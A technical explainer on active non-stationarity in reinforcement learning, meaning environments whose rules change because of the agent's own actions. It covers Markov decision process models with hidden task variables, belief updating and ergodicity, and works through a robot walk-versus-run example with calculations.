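# Active non-stationarity in reinforcement learning: environments that change because of what the agent does

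## What makes a change in the environment active rather than passive?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The environment is everything the agent interacts with. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment (such as the position of the pieces on a board or the angles of a robot's joints), picks an action, and receives a number called the reward. The action also moves the environment into a new state. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it has to work that out from the rewards.

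The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, written $\pi$. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state. A good one collects a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, where $0 \le \gamma < 1$, sets how much less later rewards count. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward that comes ten steps after the next one gets about a third of the weight. The agent aims to find a policy that maximizes expected return.

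The usual mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Often the agent cannot see the whole state, just as a poker player cannot see the other hands. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, therefore adds an observation function $x(o|s)$, which gives the chance of seeing observation $o$ when the true state is $s$. The agent must then form a belief, a probability distribution over the states it might be in, and revise it as observations arrive.

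An MDP is stationary when its transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time. The state may still change at every step; the rules that govern those changes stay as they are. Chandak, Shankar and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments*, spell out the consequence: in a stationary environment the performance of any given policy is a constant, the same next year as today. (Statisticians who study time series use the word differently, for a series whose distribution looks the same wherever one cuts into it. An agent's rewards can climb for weeks as it learns, and the environment can still be stationary in the sense that matters here.)

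Real environments are rarely so obliging. Traffic, machines and customers all change, and sometimes they change because of what the agent did.

### Scope and driver

The standard vocabulary for such changes comes from *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020), a review of agents that must keep learning, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2022. It describes a changing environment as one that passes from task to task. Each task, $z$, is a stationary MDP with its own transition probabilities and rewards. In the extreme case, the task changes at every time step. One of the review's examples is an agent that drives a taxi. Traffic and demand follow different patterns in the morning rush, at lunchtime and in the evening, so $z$ takes a different value in each period. If the agent does not know the current value, it has to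 infer it from the state of the roads.

Khetarpal and colleagues describe any changing environment along two dimensions. One is the scope of the change, meaning which parts of the problem change: the states, the actions, the rewards, the transition probabilities, the observation function, or the set of possible observations. Most researchers let only the rewards, the transition probabilities, or both vary. A few have studied agents whose available actions or sensors change. When they wrote their review, Khetarpal and colleagues knew of no method that let everything change at once.

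The driver of the change is its cause, or more exactly the part the agent plays in it. It takes one of four values: stationary, passive, active or hybrid. To state the definition, let $f(i,t)$ stand for any component of the problem at time $t$, where $i$ is that component's input. For the reward function, $i$ is a state and an action, and $f(i,t)$ is the reward they earn at time $t$. The driver is stationary if the expected value $\mathbb{E}[f(i,t)]$ is the same at all times, for every input. Where the expected value at time $t$ differs from that at some later time $t'$, the change is passive if

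$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(i,t)] - \mathbb{E}[f(i,t')]\,\bigr| \;\perp\!\!\!\perp\; a$$

and active if

$$\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[f(i,t)] - \mathbb{E}[f(i,t')]\,\bigr| \;\not\!\perp\!\!\!\perp\; a$$

The double bar means "is statistically independent of", the slash negates it, and $a$ is the agent's action. A change is active if its size depends on what the agent does, and passive if it doesn't. Each label applies only if its condition holds for every action, time and input at which a change occurs. If the change depends on the agent in some cases but not others, the driver is hybrid. For example, a single reward that drifts by itself makes an otherwise active environment hybrid.

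A change can count as passive under the formula even when the agent's behaviour determines it. Suppose a reward is now 0, and the agent's behaviour decides whether it will become +1 or −1. The size of the change is 1 either way, so the formula makes it passive. A safer test is counterfactual. A change is active if the agent would now face different rules had it behaved differently, with everything outside the agent held fixed. Chandak and colleagues define the passive case in nearly this way. They divide the agent's life into episodes and call the change passive if the probability distribution of a policy's performance in the next episode, given its performance in the present one, is the same whichever policy the agent follows in the present one.

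The taxi example has a passive driver of change, because the morning rush begins at the same hour whatever the taxi did yesterday. Motor wear from hard use is an active driver, because a robot that ran yesterday is slower today than it would have been if it had walked. (Real motors also corrode by themselves, as Chandak and colleagues observe, so a motor that changes only through use is an idealisation.) Public health is hybrid, because the treatments available in past decades have altered the health of the population that doctors now treat, while hospitals and infrastructure have changed for other reasons. Under a passive driver, the next value of the task variable $z$ depends only on its present value, while under an active driver it also depends on the agent's state and action.

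Khetarpal and colleagues also use "stationary" for multi-task learning, where the tasks vary but come from a fixed distribution that the agent cannot influence. For example, an agent may face a different maze every morning, with each maze drawn from the same distribution.

The cause of the change hardly matters if the agent will never alter its behaviour. If a robot has always run and always will, one can extrapolate its decline without knowing whether corrosion or running is to blame. Chandak and colleagues note that their own forecasting method makes no effective distinction between active and passive change in that situation. The cause matters when predicting what would happen if the robot walked instead.

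### Active change and state change

Active non-stationarity requires the agent's actions to change the environment's rules, not just its state. If changing the state were enough, the term would apply to every agent with any influence on its environment. A chess move, for example, changes which moves are possible next, but the rules of chess stay the same.

The distinction between a change in the state and a change in the environment is less clear than chess makes it seem. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, an argument that deployed agents should never stop learning, discuss the system that the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced in 2021 to match drivers with passengers. Each match moves a driver across the city and so alters the matches available a few minutes later. Behdin and colleagues class this as "action-induced non-stationarity" and name it as the main difficulty of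 the deployment. But if the drivers' positions are part of the state, as they naturally would be, a match changes only the state, just as a move does in chess, and the same positions and requests still lead to the same odds. Their other example is more convincing. A recommender system that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes its users' tastes, which the system cannot observe directly.

The formal definition does not help separate the two examples. It treats the environment as a function of the agent's entire history. Since no history ever recurs, every step by this definition brings a new environment for all future interactions, even in chess.

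A deeper difficulty is that the recommender can be treated in the same way as Lyft. If the user's tastes are added to the state, hidden or not, fixed rules describe how they respond to suggestions. Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that any source of non-stationarity can be put into an unobserved state, which results in a stationary POMDP. When there is a delay, for example, the agent has already chosen actions whose effects it has yet to see. If it ignores those pending actions, the same choice in the same state will lead to different results on different occasions, and the environment seems to change in response to the agent. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a thesis that adopts the review's passive and active drivers, classes this as active non-stationarity and traces it to the agent's partial knowledge. The apparent change disappears when the pending actions are added to the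 state.

Whether something counts as a change of rules depends partly on what the modeller includes in the state. Khetarpal and colleagues treat changing rules and partly hidden state as complementary views of one problem. The distinction still matters because the agent has to act on the state it has, and if it cannot observe motor wear or a user's tastes, changes in them will look like changes in the rules. Describing the problem as one with hidden state also doesn't make it easier to learn. Standard methods for learning from a single endless stream of experience assume that the agent can always get back to any state, but a health service, for example, cannot return to the 1990s. One practical reading is that a change is active when the agent's behaviour alters something that affects later transitions or rewards but lies outside the state it works with.

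### Active change and shifting data

As an agent learns, its behaviour changes, and this changes what it observes even if the environment stays the same. In a fixed maze, for example, an untrained agent sees the first few rooms over and over, but after some practice it reaches rooms it has never seen.

*A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes virtual drift from real drift, using terms from work on classifying data streams. In virtual drift, inputs come from a new region, but the correct answers for all the old inputs stay the same. In real drift, the correct answer changes for inputs the learner has already met. In the paper's example, a robot earns 10 points for touching a certain object. If a second object appears that the robot should leave alone, the drift is virtual, because what the robot learned about the first object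 is still true. If touching the first object now brings a punishment, the drift is real, and acting on what the robot learned is harmful. According to the paper, the shift that an agent causes by improving its policy in a stationary environment is mainly virtual.

The distinction between real and virtual drift is independent of the one between active and passive. If someone outside switched the robot's reward, the drift is real and passive. In the maze, the agent causes a large shift in its data without any active non-stationarity. A change is active only if the rules change and the agent's behaviour is one of the reasons.

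### Active change and restless algorithms

Some of the instability in reinforcement learning comes from the learning method. In temporal-difference learning, the agent estimates the return it can expect from each state. It corrects each estimate towards a target, which is the reward it has just received plus its discounted estimate for the next state. Because that second estimate is also being learned, the target changes with the data the agent gathers. Exploration bonuses, which add a little to the reward for states and actions the agent has seldom tried, have a similar effect because they shrink as the agent tries them.

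Chandak and colleagues concede that one could view such bonuses as active non-stationarity, but set both phenomena aside as "only artifacts of the learning algorithm" because the underlying environment never changes. Khetarpal and colleagues seem to disagree, at least about bonuses. They describe active non-stationarity as foundational to research on curiosity, in which agents reward themselves for novelty.

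The disagreement over whether curiosity counts as active non-stationarity is mostly about where the environment ends. Visiting a room doesn't change the maze, but it does reduce the novelty reward for returning there. An agent that maximises this reward therefore changes its own reward function by acting, just as a robot changes its own dynamics by wearing out a motor. Curiosity counts as active non-stationarity when the intrinsic reward is part of the problem the agent is solving, but not when the bonus is only a means of solving some other, stationary problem. The moving target in temporal-difference learning doesn't count wherever the boundary is drawn, because it is an estimate rather than a reward.

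### How common each driver is in the literature

Khetarpal and colleagues judged that passive settings account for the "clear majority of experiments" in continual reinforcement learning. They gave no count, but their judgement is consistent with how researchers usually set up the problem. The experimenter chooses a list of tasks, and in the common multi-task formulation the agent has no control over their order. The reviewers also cited a good deal of work on active settings, in which agents generate their own goals, practice environments, curricula or opponents. Hybrid settings were less common in the literature, but the reviewers thought they best represented many real applications. Chandak and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the narrower field of estimating a policy's future performance from old data, where the five closest earlier methods they identified all assumed passive change.

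Recent surveys have done little to correct this, and most no longer sort problems by what drives the change. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) borrows the earlier review's general definition of a changing problem but classifies scenarios by other features: whether rewards, transition probabilities or both differ between tasks, whether the agent knows which task it is in, and whether it is tested on old tasks as well as new ones. It reports that the sequence of tasks is typically fixed, though researchers sometimes generate it dynamically. Benchmarks also tend to use fixed sequences. Continual World, for instance, puts the agent through ten or twenty robotic manipulation tasks in a set order.

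*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt without further training, using the record of past interaction in their input. It proposes labelling every experiment by what changes, how the change unfolds over time, and how easily the agent can observe it. A motor that slowly loses power would be labelled "dynamics/gradual/partial" whether the cause was rust or the agent running it hard, although the sensible responses to these causes are quite different.

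*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey of deployed systems, does not distinguish active from passive non-stationarity, but its main case study contains both. HeartSteps is a health programme that uses phones and wearable devices to suggest that people go for a walk. If it sends too many suggestions, people get used to them and stop responding, which is a change the agent causes. The researchers caused the other change by moving from healthy but sedentary adults in the first deployment to people with mildly raised blood pressure in the second.

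Researchers who write about what happens after deployment make more use of the distinction, though under other names. Behdin and colleagues list action-induced change separately from changes outside the agent's control, such as seasons and ageing hardware. They call it the primary challenge in only one of their three case studies, Lyft. In the other two, a code-completion tool and the transfer of robots from simulation to reality, they think it is likely but not the main challenge. Three hand-picked cases, one of them doubtful for the reason given above, are weak evidence about how often deployed agents change their own environments.

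*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "endogenous" non-stationarity. In an ordinary MDP, the transition probabilities and rewards do not depend on the agent's policy. The paper argues that deployment breaks this assumption, because people, institutions and other algorithms adapt to what a system does. "Endogenous" is narrower than "active" because it applies only where other agents respond, so it covers the recommender's users but not the robot's motors.

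## How is an environment that responds to the agent written as a Markov process?

Models of active change usually use the task variable $z$ to represent whatever the agent alters outside its own state, such as the condition of a motor, and specify how $z$ changes. The transition and reward functions take $z$ as an extra input, $p(s'|s,a,z)$ and $r(s,a,z)$, and the environment's rules change over time only because $z$ does. Models in this family differ mainly in whether $z$ stays fixed, changes on its own, or responds to the agent.

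### A task variable that stays fixed

Someone who picks up an unfamiliar baseball bat doesn't have to learn to swing from scratch. The weight and length are new, but the rest of the problem is the same. Doshi-Velez and Konidaris (2013), in *Hidden Parameter Markov Decision Processes*, built a model on this observation. A hidden-parameter MDP is a family of MDPs that share their states and actions and differ in a few numbers, such as the bat's weight and length, which fix the transition probabilities. The numbers take random values at the start of each task, always from the same distribution, and keep them until the next task. The agent cannot see them, though it does know when it has a new bat. (In the original model the rewards are the same for every task. Later versions let them depend on the hidden numbers too.)

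Doshi-Velez and Konidaris tested the idea on a standard control problem in which a cart has to keep a pole upright, varying the pole's mass and length. They gave their model 50 data points from the current pole, along with earlier data from seven mass-and-length settings. Its mean squared error in predicting the motion was about thirty times smaller than that of a model given only the 50 points. A model that pooled all the data, as if they came from a single pole, did almost as well overall. Their model was better than the pooled one at predicting velocities, which mass and length directly affect, with an error three to six times smaller.

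Since $z$ is constant during a task, the agent cannot influence it and only has to find out what it is. Khetarpal and colleagues therefore classify the driver as stationary.

### A task variable that moves by itself

*An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Yeung and Zhang, 2000) lets $z$ change at any time step. Its hidden-mode MDP has a small number of modes, each with its own transition probabilities and rewards. The mode follows a Markov chain, changing from $z$ to $z'$ with a fixed probability $p(z'|z)$. For example, an elevator controller might face one mode in the morning rush, one in the evening rush and one during the rest of the day. An emergency meeting in the administrative office may change the mode, but the elevator's actions don't affect whether the meeting happens.

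The probability of moving from one combination of state and mode to another is then a product:

$$p(s',z'|s,z,a) = p(s'|s,a,z)\;p(z'|z)$$

This factoring leaves far fewer transition probabilities to learn. Choi and colleagues tested it on a traffic problem in which one lane of a road is blocked and two traffic lights let cars through from either side. The problem has 8 states, 2 actions and 3 traffic modes. A general POMDP over the 24 combinations of state and mode has 1,152 transition probabilities, while the hidden-mode model has 393. In their experiments, the hidden-mode model became accurate with less data. It also handled problems with several hundred states and a few modes, which the general model could not finish in a reasonable time.

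*Deep Reinforcement Learning amidst Lifelong Non-Stationarity* (Xie, Harrison and Finn, 2020) uses a continuous $z$ that changes between episodes, again by a rule of the form $p(z'|z)$. This model, called a dynamic-parameter MDP, suits things that drift, such as the weather or the preferences of a person a robot assists. One neural network estimates $z$ from the record of an episode, another predicts the next $z$ from earlier estimates, and the policy receives the prediction as an additional input. In simulations, this method far outperformed methods that ignore the drift. But the model assumes that $z$ changes independently of the agent's actions, so it represents only passive non-stationarity. *Reinforcement Learning under External Influence* (2023) makes the same assumption explicitly: outside events affect the state, but the state does not affect them.

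Choi and colleagues wrote that in some applications the agent's actions might affect the mode as well as the state, and that an MDP should then replace the Markov chain that governs the modes.

### A task variable that the agent moves

An MDP differs from a Markov chain in having actions, so their suggestion amounts to replacing $p(z'|z)$ with $p(z'|s,a,z)$. The model that Khetarpal and colleagues cite for this was designed for another purpose. Ong, Png and colleagues, in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* (2010), wanted to speed up planning for robots that can sense some things accurately and others poorly. An underwater vehicle, for instance, may know its depth and heading but not its horizontal position. A mixed-observability MDP therefore splits the state into a visible part and a hidden part. If the visible part is the ordinary state $s$ and the hidden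 part is $z$, the result is a model of active change:

$$p(s',z'|s,z,a) = p(s'|s,a,z)\;p(z'|s,a,z,s')$$

This is the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any Markov process on $s$ and $z$. Khetarpal and colleagues leave out the final $s'$, which assumes that the next state gives no further information about the next $z$. This simplification is harmless for a motor that wears gradually. Modeling a robot that breaks something when it falls requires the longer form, because whether it fell is part of $s'$.

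The model can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly affects. In all the models so far, arrows run from $s$, $a$ and $z$ to the next state. In the hidden-mode MDP, the only arrow into the next $z$ comes from the current $z$. An arrow from $a$ to the next $z$ makes the change active.

The agent can also influence $z$ indirectly, through $s$. Suppose running a robot's motor hard heats it, heat wears it out, and the robot can read the temperature. The action then affects the temperature, which is part of $s$, and the temperature affects $z$ a step later. The change is active when any chain of arrows leads from an action to a later $z$. An arrow from $s$ to $z$ is not enough, because if the only relevant part of $s$ is a clock, the agent has no influence on $z$.

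| Model | How $z$ moves | Possible drivers, following Khetarpal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden-parameter MDP | Random value at the start of a task, then fixed | Stationary |
| Hidden-mode MDP | $p(z'\mid z)$ at every step | Stationary or passive |
| Dynamic-parameter MDP | $p(z'\mid z)$ between episodes | Stationary or passive |
| Mixed-observability MDP | $p(z'\mid s,a,z,s')$ at every step | Any |

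A model's name doesn't reliably indicate what a paper assumes. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) calls its model a hidden-parameter MDP, although $z$ can change within an episode in response to the state and both players' actions. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) replaces $z$ with a "context" that can depend on the whole history of states and actions. The term "mixed-observability MDP" doesn't rule out any POMDP, because, as *FHHOP* (2012) points out, any POMDP can be turned into one by putting its entire state in the hidden part. The model is informative only if $z$ is small and the paper specifies which variables directly affect it.

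### Change from one episode to the next

Often the natural unit of change is longer than a time step. A robot may work through a day on motors that are, for practical purposes, constant, and start the next day on slightly worse ones. Chandak and colleagues write this as a sequence of POMDPs, $M_1, M_2, \dots$, with one for each episode. Let $H_i$ be the history of episode $i$, meaning all its observations, actions and rewards in order. The next POMDP depends on the present one and on that history:

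$$\mathcal{T}(m,h,m') = \Pr(M_{i+1}=m' \mid M_i=m,\ H_i=h)$$

Here the POMDP takes the role of $z$, and a whole episode takes the role of the action. Because $h$ is the full record, the next day's motors can depend on how often the robot ran, or on whether it rested in between. A step-by-step model can represent that only if $z$ (or $s$) includes a running tally. The graph has one column per episode, and removing the arrows from one episode's decisions to the next episode's POMDP leaves a passive model. For simplicity, Chandak and colleagues mostly consider dependence on only the latest episode, though their results extend to dependence on several.

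The function $\mathcal{T}$ has no time index, so the environment changes according to fixed rules. Learning requires some regularity of this kind. Choi and colleagues call learning impossible when there is no regularity in how the environment changes, and Khetarpal and colleagues likewise observe that arbitrary change gives no consistent signal to learn from. Fixed rules for $z$ are one way to supply this regularity, and they can be estimated from logs of past behaviour.

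### What the agent can infer about z

An agent that cannot see $z$ can still keep a belief about it, $b(z)$. Suppose it takes action $a$ in state $s$, arrives in state $s'$, and receives an observation $o$ that depends on the new value $z'$. The old value could have been anything the belief allows, so the probability of ending up with $z'$ and seeing all this is a sum over old values. Dividing by the total over all $z'$ gives the new belief, in the form that appears in *Belief-Grounded Networks for Accelerated Robot Learning under Partial Observability* (2020):

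$$b'(z') = \eta\; p(o|s',z',a)\sum_{z} p(s'|s,a,z)\;p(z'|s,a,z,s')\;b(z)$$

The constant $\eta$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Inside the sum, $p(z'|s,a,z,s')$ accounts for how $z$ may have changed, which is the prediction step. The other two probabilities adjust the belief to fit the evidence. The new state $s'$ is evidence about the old $z$, since a robot that covered little ground probably already had a worn motor. The observation is evidence about the new value, $z'$.

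Suppose, for example, that a machine is either good or worn, and its operator believes it is worn with probability 0.1. In each period, hard use wears out a good machine with probability 0.2 and gentle use with probability 0.02. Wear is permanent. At the end of the period, the machine fails with probability 0.4 if it is worn and 0.1 if it is good. The operator sees failures but not wear. There is no other state to track, so the term for $s'$ drops out.

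After a period of hard use, the predicted probability of wear is

$$0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.28$$

If the machine then fails, the belief becomes

$$\frac{0.28 \times 0.4}{0.28 \times 0.4 + 0.72 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.112}{0.184} \approx 0.61$$

With gentle use, the prediction is 0.118, and the belief after a failure is about 0.35. The operator sees one failure in both cases but reaches different conclusions because they know how the machine was treated.

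A passive model cannot use that knowledge because its prediction step applies the same rate of wear however the machine is used. Fitting the model to records of good machines, with equal amounts of hard and gentle use, would give a rate of 0.11.

| | Predicted wear | Belief after a failure | Belief after no failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard use | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.21 |
| Gentle use | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
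| Passive model, either use | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.14 |

The passive model underestimates the damage to a machine after hard use and overestimates it after gentle use. The last column shows, perhaps more surprisingly, that the operator should be twice as worried about the machine after a period of hard use without a failure as before it. The lack of a failure is evidence that the machine is in good condition, but that evidence is too weak to offset the damage the hard use probably caused.

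The belief after an update, averaged over what the operator might observe, equals the prediction. For hard use, this average is $0.184 \times 0.61 + 0.816 \times 0.21 \approx 0.28$. Observing evidence therefore doesn't change the belief on average. When $z$ is fixed, the average belief stays at 0.1. In a passive model it may drift, but by the same amount whatever the agent does. The choice of action changes the average only in an active model, here to 0.28 or 0.12.

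With or without active change, actions also determine how much the agent learns. In an example from *Poincaré Meets Bellman* (2025), an agent that only waits has no grounds for concluding that two situations are alike under the action it has never tried. Likewise, an operator who leaves the machine switched off sees no failures and learns nothing about wear. In an active model, hard use may earn immediate reward, reveal something about the machine and damage it, so a good plan has to weigh all three effects.

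In principle, the agent can do this weighing by treating its belief as part of the state. Ong and colleagues describe a POMDP as an MDP whose states are beliefs. These beliefs can be very large, but splitting the state into visible and hidden parts makes them smaller. In their underwater vehicle example, there are 100 possible horizontal positions, 5 depths and 25 headings, so a belief over the full state needs a probability for each of 12,500 combinations. If the vehicle knows its depth and heading, it only needs a belief over the 100 positions. In the machine example, a single number is enough no matter how many visible states one adds.

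### Non-stationary or partly hidden?

An engineer who treats wear as a hidden part of the machine's state can describe the machine with rules that stay constant. An operator who doesn't know about wear would think the rules change over time.

Khetarpal and colleagues state as a proposition that non-stationary MDPs and POMDPs are equivalent. An MDP whose transition probabilities and rewards depend on time, $p(s'|s,a,t)$ and $r(s,a,t)$, becomes a stationary POMDP if the state is expanded to $\hat{s} = [s,t]$ and the agent observes only $s$. It is stationary because time is now part of the state. In the other direction, they argue that any POMDP can be read as a non-stationary MDP, since the observation and the time together uniquely identify the state.

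Adding time to the state works better for passive change than for active change. It is enough if the rules depend only on time. But two identical machines have different failure rates at the same $t$ if one has been used harder than the other. For active change, the larger state has to contain $z$, or enough of the history to work out the probabilities of its values. Within a single run, time does identify the hidden state, because each moment occurs only once. In another run, however, the same time and observation may go with a different hidden state.

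The equivalence also holds for active change when $z$ replaces $t$, so "non-stationary" describes a relation between an environment and an agent. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) defines non-stationarity "with respect to an agent". Under this definition, an environment can be non-stationary for an agent because the agent's senses are limited or because it cannot remember enough of what it has seen.

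Action delay is the clearest example, because the hidden variable is the agent's own earlier action. Suppose a robot in a corridor carries out each command one step late. If the agent commands "left" when the robot is at position 3, the robot moves to position 4 if the previous command was "right" and to position 2 if it was "left".

Here $z$ is the pending command, and the next $z$ is whatever the agent commands now. Adding the pending commands to the state restores stationarity, but with a delay of $\Delta$ steps it multiplies the number of possible states by $|A|^{\Delta}$. For four actions and a delay of five steps, that factor is 1,024.

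*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* therefore also considers "memoryless" agents, which act on the last state they observed and ignore the pending commands. For some delayed problems, the best such policy has to change over time, and any fixed one does worse. The thesis accordingly trains memoryless policies that vary with time, which means choosing to treat the problem as non-stationary even though a stationary description is available. (The same choice arises with curiosity, where adding visit counts to the state makes a novelty reward stationary, and with learning opponents, whose parameters can serve as $z$.)

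### The objection that it is all one larger problem

If adding $z$ to the state always makes the rules constant, active non-stationarity may not be a separate subject. There would only be stationary problems of different sizes, and the field has had methods for those for decades. Chandak and colleagues raise this objection to their own formulation, which uses a sequence of POMDPs. They concede that all the episodes could instead be joined into one long episode of a "mega" POMDP.

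The objection is mathematically correct. The answers to it are about what an agent can do with the larger problem once someone has written it down.

One answer is that the agent still cannot see $z$. The operator in the example knew the wear rates and failure rates and needed only to apply Bayes' rule. A learning agent must also estimate those rates from failures alone, without observing whether the machine was worn. This rules out some standard tools. According to Chandak and colleagues, existing methods for estimating a policy's value from a single unending stream of data assume that the agent observes the true state. These methods also assume that the data come from the steady state that a policy reaches in the long run, and there may be no such data while the environment is still changing.

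The larger problem may also be impractically large. Someone who doesn't know which parts of the past matter has to include all of it to be safe, and Khetarpal and colleagues note that an arbitrary non-stationary MDP corresponds to a POMDP with unlimited dependence on history. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) argues that this mismatch between problem and agent is unavoidable when the agent is part of its environment, because the environment then has more capacity than the agent. Such an agent may be unable to represent the best fixed policy and should keep adjusting an approximate one. This objection to enlarging the state is strong for a recommender system with millions of users, but it doesn't apply to the machine, where adding wear to the state only doubles the number of states.

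The most serious difficulty is irreversible change, because methods for a single unending stream generally assume ergodicity, which means that the agent can return to any state. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives the classical definition, under which an MDP is ergodic if its states form a single recurrent class under every deterministic stationary policy. Whatever fixed rule the agent follows, it will keep returning to every state. Permanent wear violates this condition because a worn machine never returns to good condition.

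An agent learns from its mistakes by revisiting states. An operator with one machine sees it change from good to worn at most once, which provides very little evidence about whether gentle use causes wear with probability 0.02 or 0.05. A factory that keeps replacing its machines can estimate this probability much better, because each replacement is a return to the good state.

*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* also considers a weaker condition than ergodicity, that a process settles into the same long-run pattern wherever it starts. The machine meets this condition because it ends up worn under either hard or gentle use. But this creates a new problem if the agent maximises its average reward over an infinite future, as is common for problems without episodes. A good machine lasts 5 periods on average under hard use and 50 under gentle use, but neither span affects an infinite average.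 If hard use earns slightly more per period on a worn machine, the agent will therefore use the machine hard from the first day. The average reward exists, but maximising it leads to a policy that no owner of a machine would want. A discounted return does count the early periods, so it can favour gentle use.

This argument, however, is about irreversible change, which is different from active change. *Poincaré Meets Bellman* distinguishes non-stationarity from non-ergodicity and notes that a process can be non-ergodic even if its laws never change. An example is a hidden parameter that takes one random value for the agent's entire life. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) uses a similar example, in which chance places the agent in one of two states and it can never reach the other. Passive change, such as rust, can also be irreversible. Some active change is easy to undo. For example, a robot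 with delayed commands can restore any queue of pending commands by issuing them again. Change that is both active and irreversible deserves special care because the agent can avoid it, but only if it accounts for it beforehand.

Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same difficulties and would abandon the MDP. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) consider four foundations of the field antithetical to continual learning: the MDP, the focus on optimal policies, the expected sum of rewards as the main measure, and benchmarks divided into episodes. Behdin and colleagues also reject the MDP for continual learning, favouring a history-based formalism in which "state" means the agent's summary of its past rather than a property of the environment. *Ergodic Risk Measures* partly corrects this view by proving that the need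 to keep learning for ever can arise whether or not the environment is ergodic.

The history-based formalism makes very few assumptions, so it is hard to find a false one. But it has no separate variable for the machine's condition, and so no causal link from hard use to wear. A modeller who wants to know how much of the wear the agent caused has to add that variable back.

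## What does an agent lose by treating changes it causes as outside changes?

Chandak and colleagues illustrate the loss with a toy problem, RoboToy. A robot performs one task a day, either walking or running. Walking earns a reward of 8. Running finishes the task sooner and earns 10, but it wears out the motors, which lowers the returns of both walking and running on all later days by a small fraction $\alpha$. The example leaves the value of $\alpha$ open. Suppose it is 0.01, so that each day of running multiplies every later return by 0.99. (The figures for RoboToy below are calculations from the example, not results from the paper.)

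Wear lowers both returns in the same proportion, so running always earns 25% more than walking on the day itself. A method that tracks the best action each day will therefore run every day. However long the robot lasts, its total earnings cannot exceed

$$10 + 10(0.99) + 10(0.99)^2 + \dots = \frac{10}{1-0.99} = 1{,}000$$

A robot that always walks reaches 1,000 after 125 days and goes on earning 8 a day.

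The running robot does better at first. After $T$ days it has earned $1{,}000\,(1-0.99^T)$, while the walking robot has earned $8T$. After 47 days the running robot is barely ahead, with 376.5 to 376, and on day 48 it falls behind. Its daily return drops below 8 much earlier, on day 24, but it has no immediate reason to switch then, because walking with its motors in that condition would earn only 6.3.

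### Why better tracking doesn't help

As long as the robot only runs, a passive model in which motors lose 1% of their performance every day, whatever the robot does, predicts its returns perfectly. Under that model, running is also the better choice over any period, because it earns more reward and the motors decline either way. Neither planning further ahead nor collecting more data from running would correct the mistake. To correct it, the robot would have to walk for a few days and notice that the decline had stopped.

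Some recent methods concentrate on tracking changes. *Space-Sampled Value Decay* (Störck, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that has only one machine to learn from, which may change at any time. The method repeatedly picks random states and pulls their estimated values towards a baseline, so that old estimates fade unless new experience renews them. Adding it to standard algorithms improved their performance in all six of the paper's changing environments.

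Störck and colleagues give wear as a reason for needing such methods, and note that the carts in a factory transport system wear differently depending on how much each is used. But the changes in their tests come at random or at fixed times, regardless of what the agent does. One test takes a standard problem, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, and makes the engine gradually lose power. Chandak and colleagues use the same problem but make the engine lose power in proportion to the car's average speed. Forgetting is a sensible response to the first version. In the second, forgetting would help the agent estimate the engine's current power more accurately, but wouldn't show it that driving fast reduces that power.

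### The choice of objective

If the robot knows its last working day, running is the better choice near the end. With unworn motors, running today gains 2 and reduces everything the robot would earn afterwards by 1%, so it is worthwhile only if those later earnings are below 200. A robot that runs every day earns 198.4 in 22 days and 206.4 in 23, so running today is worthwhile only if at most 22 days remain after today. Wear reduces the gain and the loss in the same proportion, so the choice doesn't depend on the condition of the motors. The best plan is to walk until 23 days remain, counting the current one, and then run to the end.

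| Working life | Always walk | Always run | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 days | 184 | 206.4 | 206.4 |
| 47 days | 376 | 376.5 | 398.4 |
| 100 days | 800 | 634.0 | 822.4 |
| 365 days | 2,920 | 974.5 | 2,942.4 |

If there is no known last day, the robot might instead plan a fixed number of days ahead and make a new plan every morning. If it looks 23 days ahead, it runs every day, but if it looks 24 days ahead, it never runs, because each morning its best plan is to walk that day and start running the next. An agent that treats each day as a separate episode and maximises only that day's return has a one-day horizon, so it always runs.

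Discounting has a similar effect. With a discount factor of $\gamma$ per day, always walking is worth $8/(1-\gamma)$ and always running is worth $10/(1-0.99\gamma)$. Running is better when

$$10(1-\gamma) > 8(1-0.99\gamma), \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma < \tfrac{25}{26} \approx 0.962$$

At $\gamma = 0.95$, running is worth 168 and walking 160. At $\gamma = 0.99$, running is worth 503 and walking 800. The length of a time step matters as much as the discount factor. If a robot chooses an action every minute and discounts by 0.99 per step, a reward 24 hours away gets about one two-millionth of the weight of an immediate one. Such a robot would run, even though 0.99 seems high enough to give distant rewards substantial weight.

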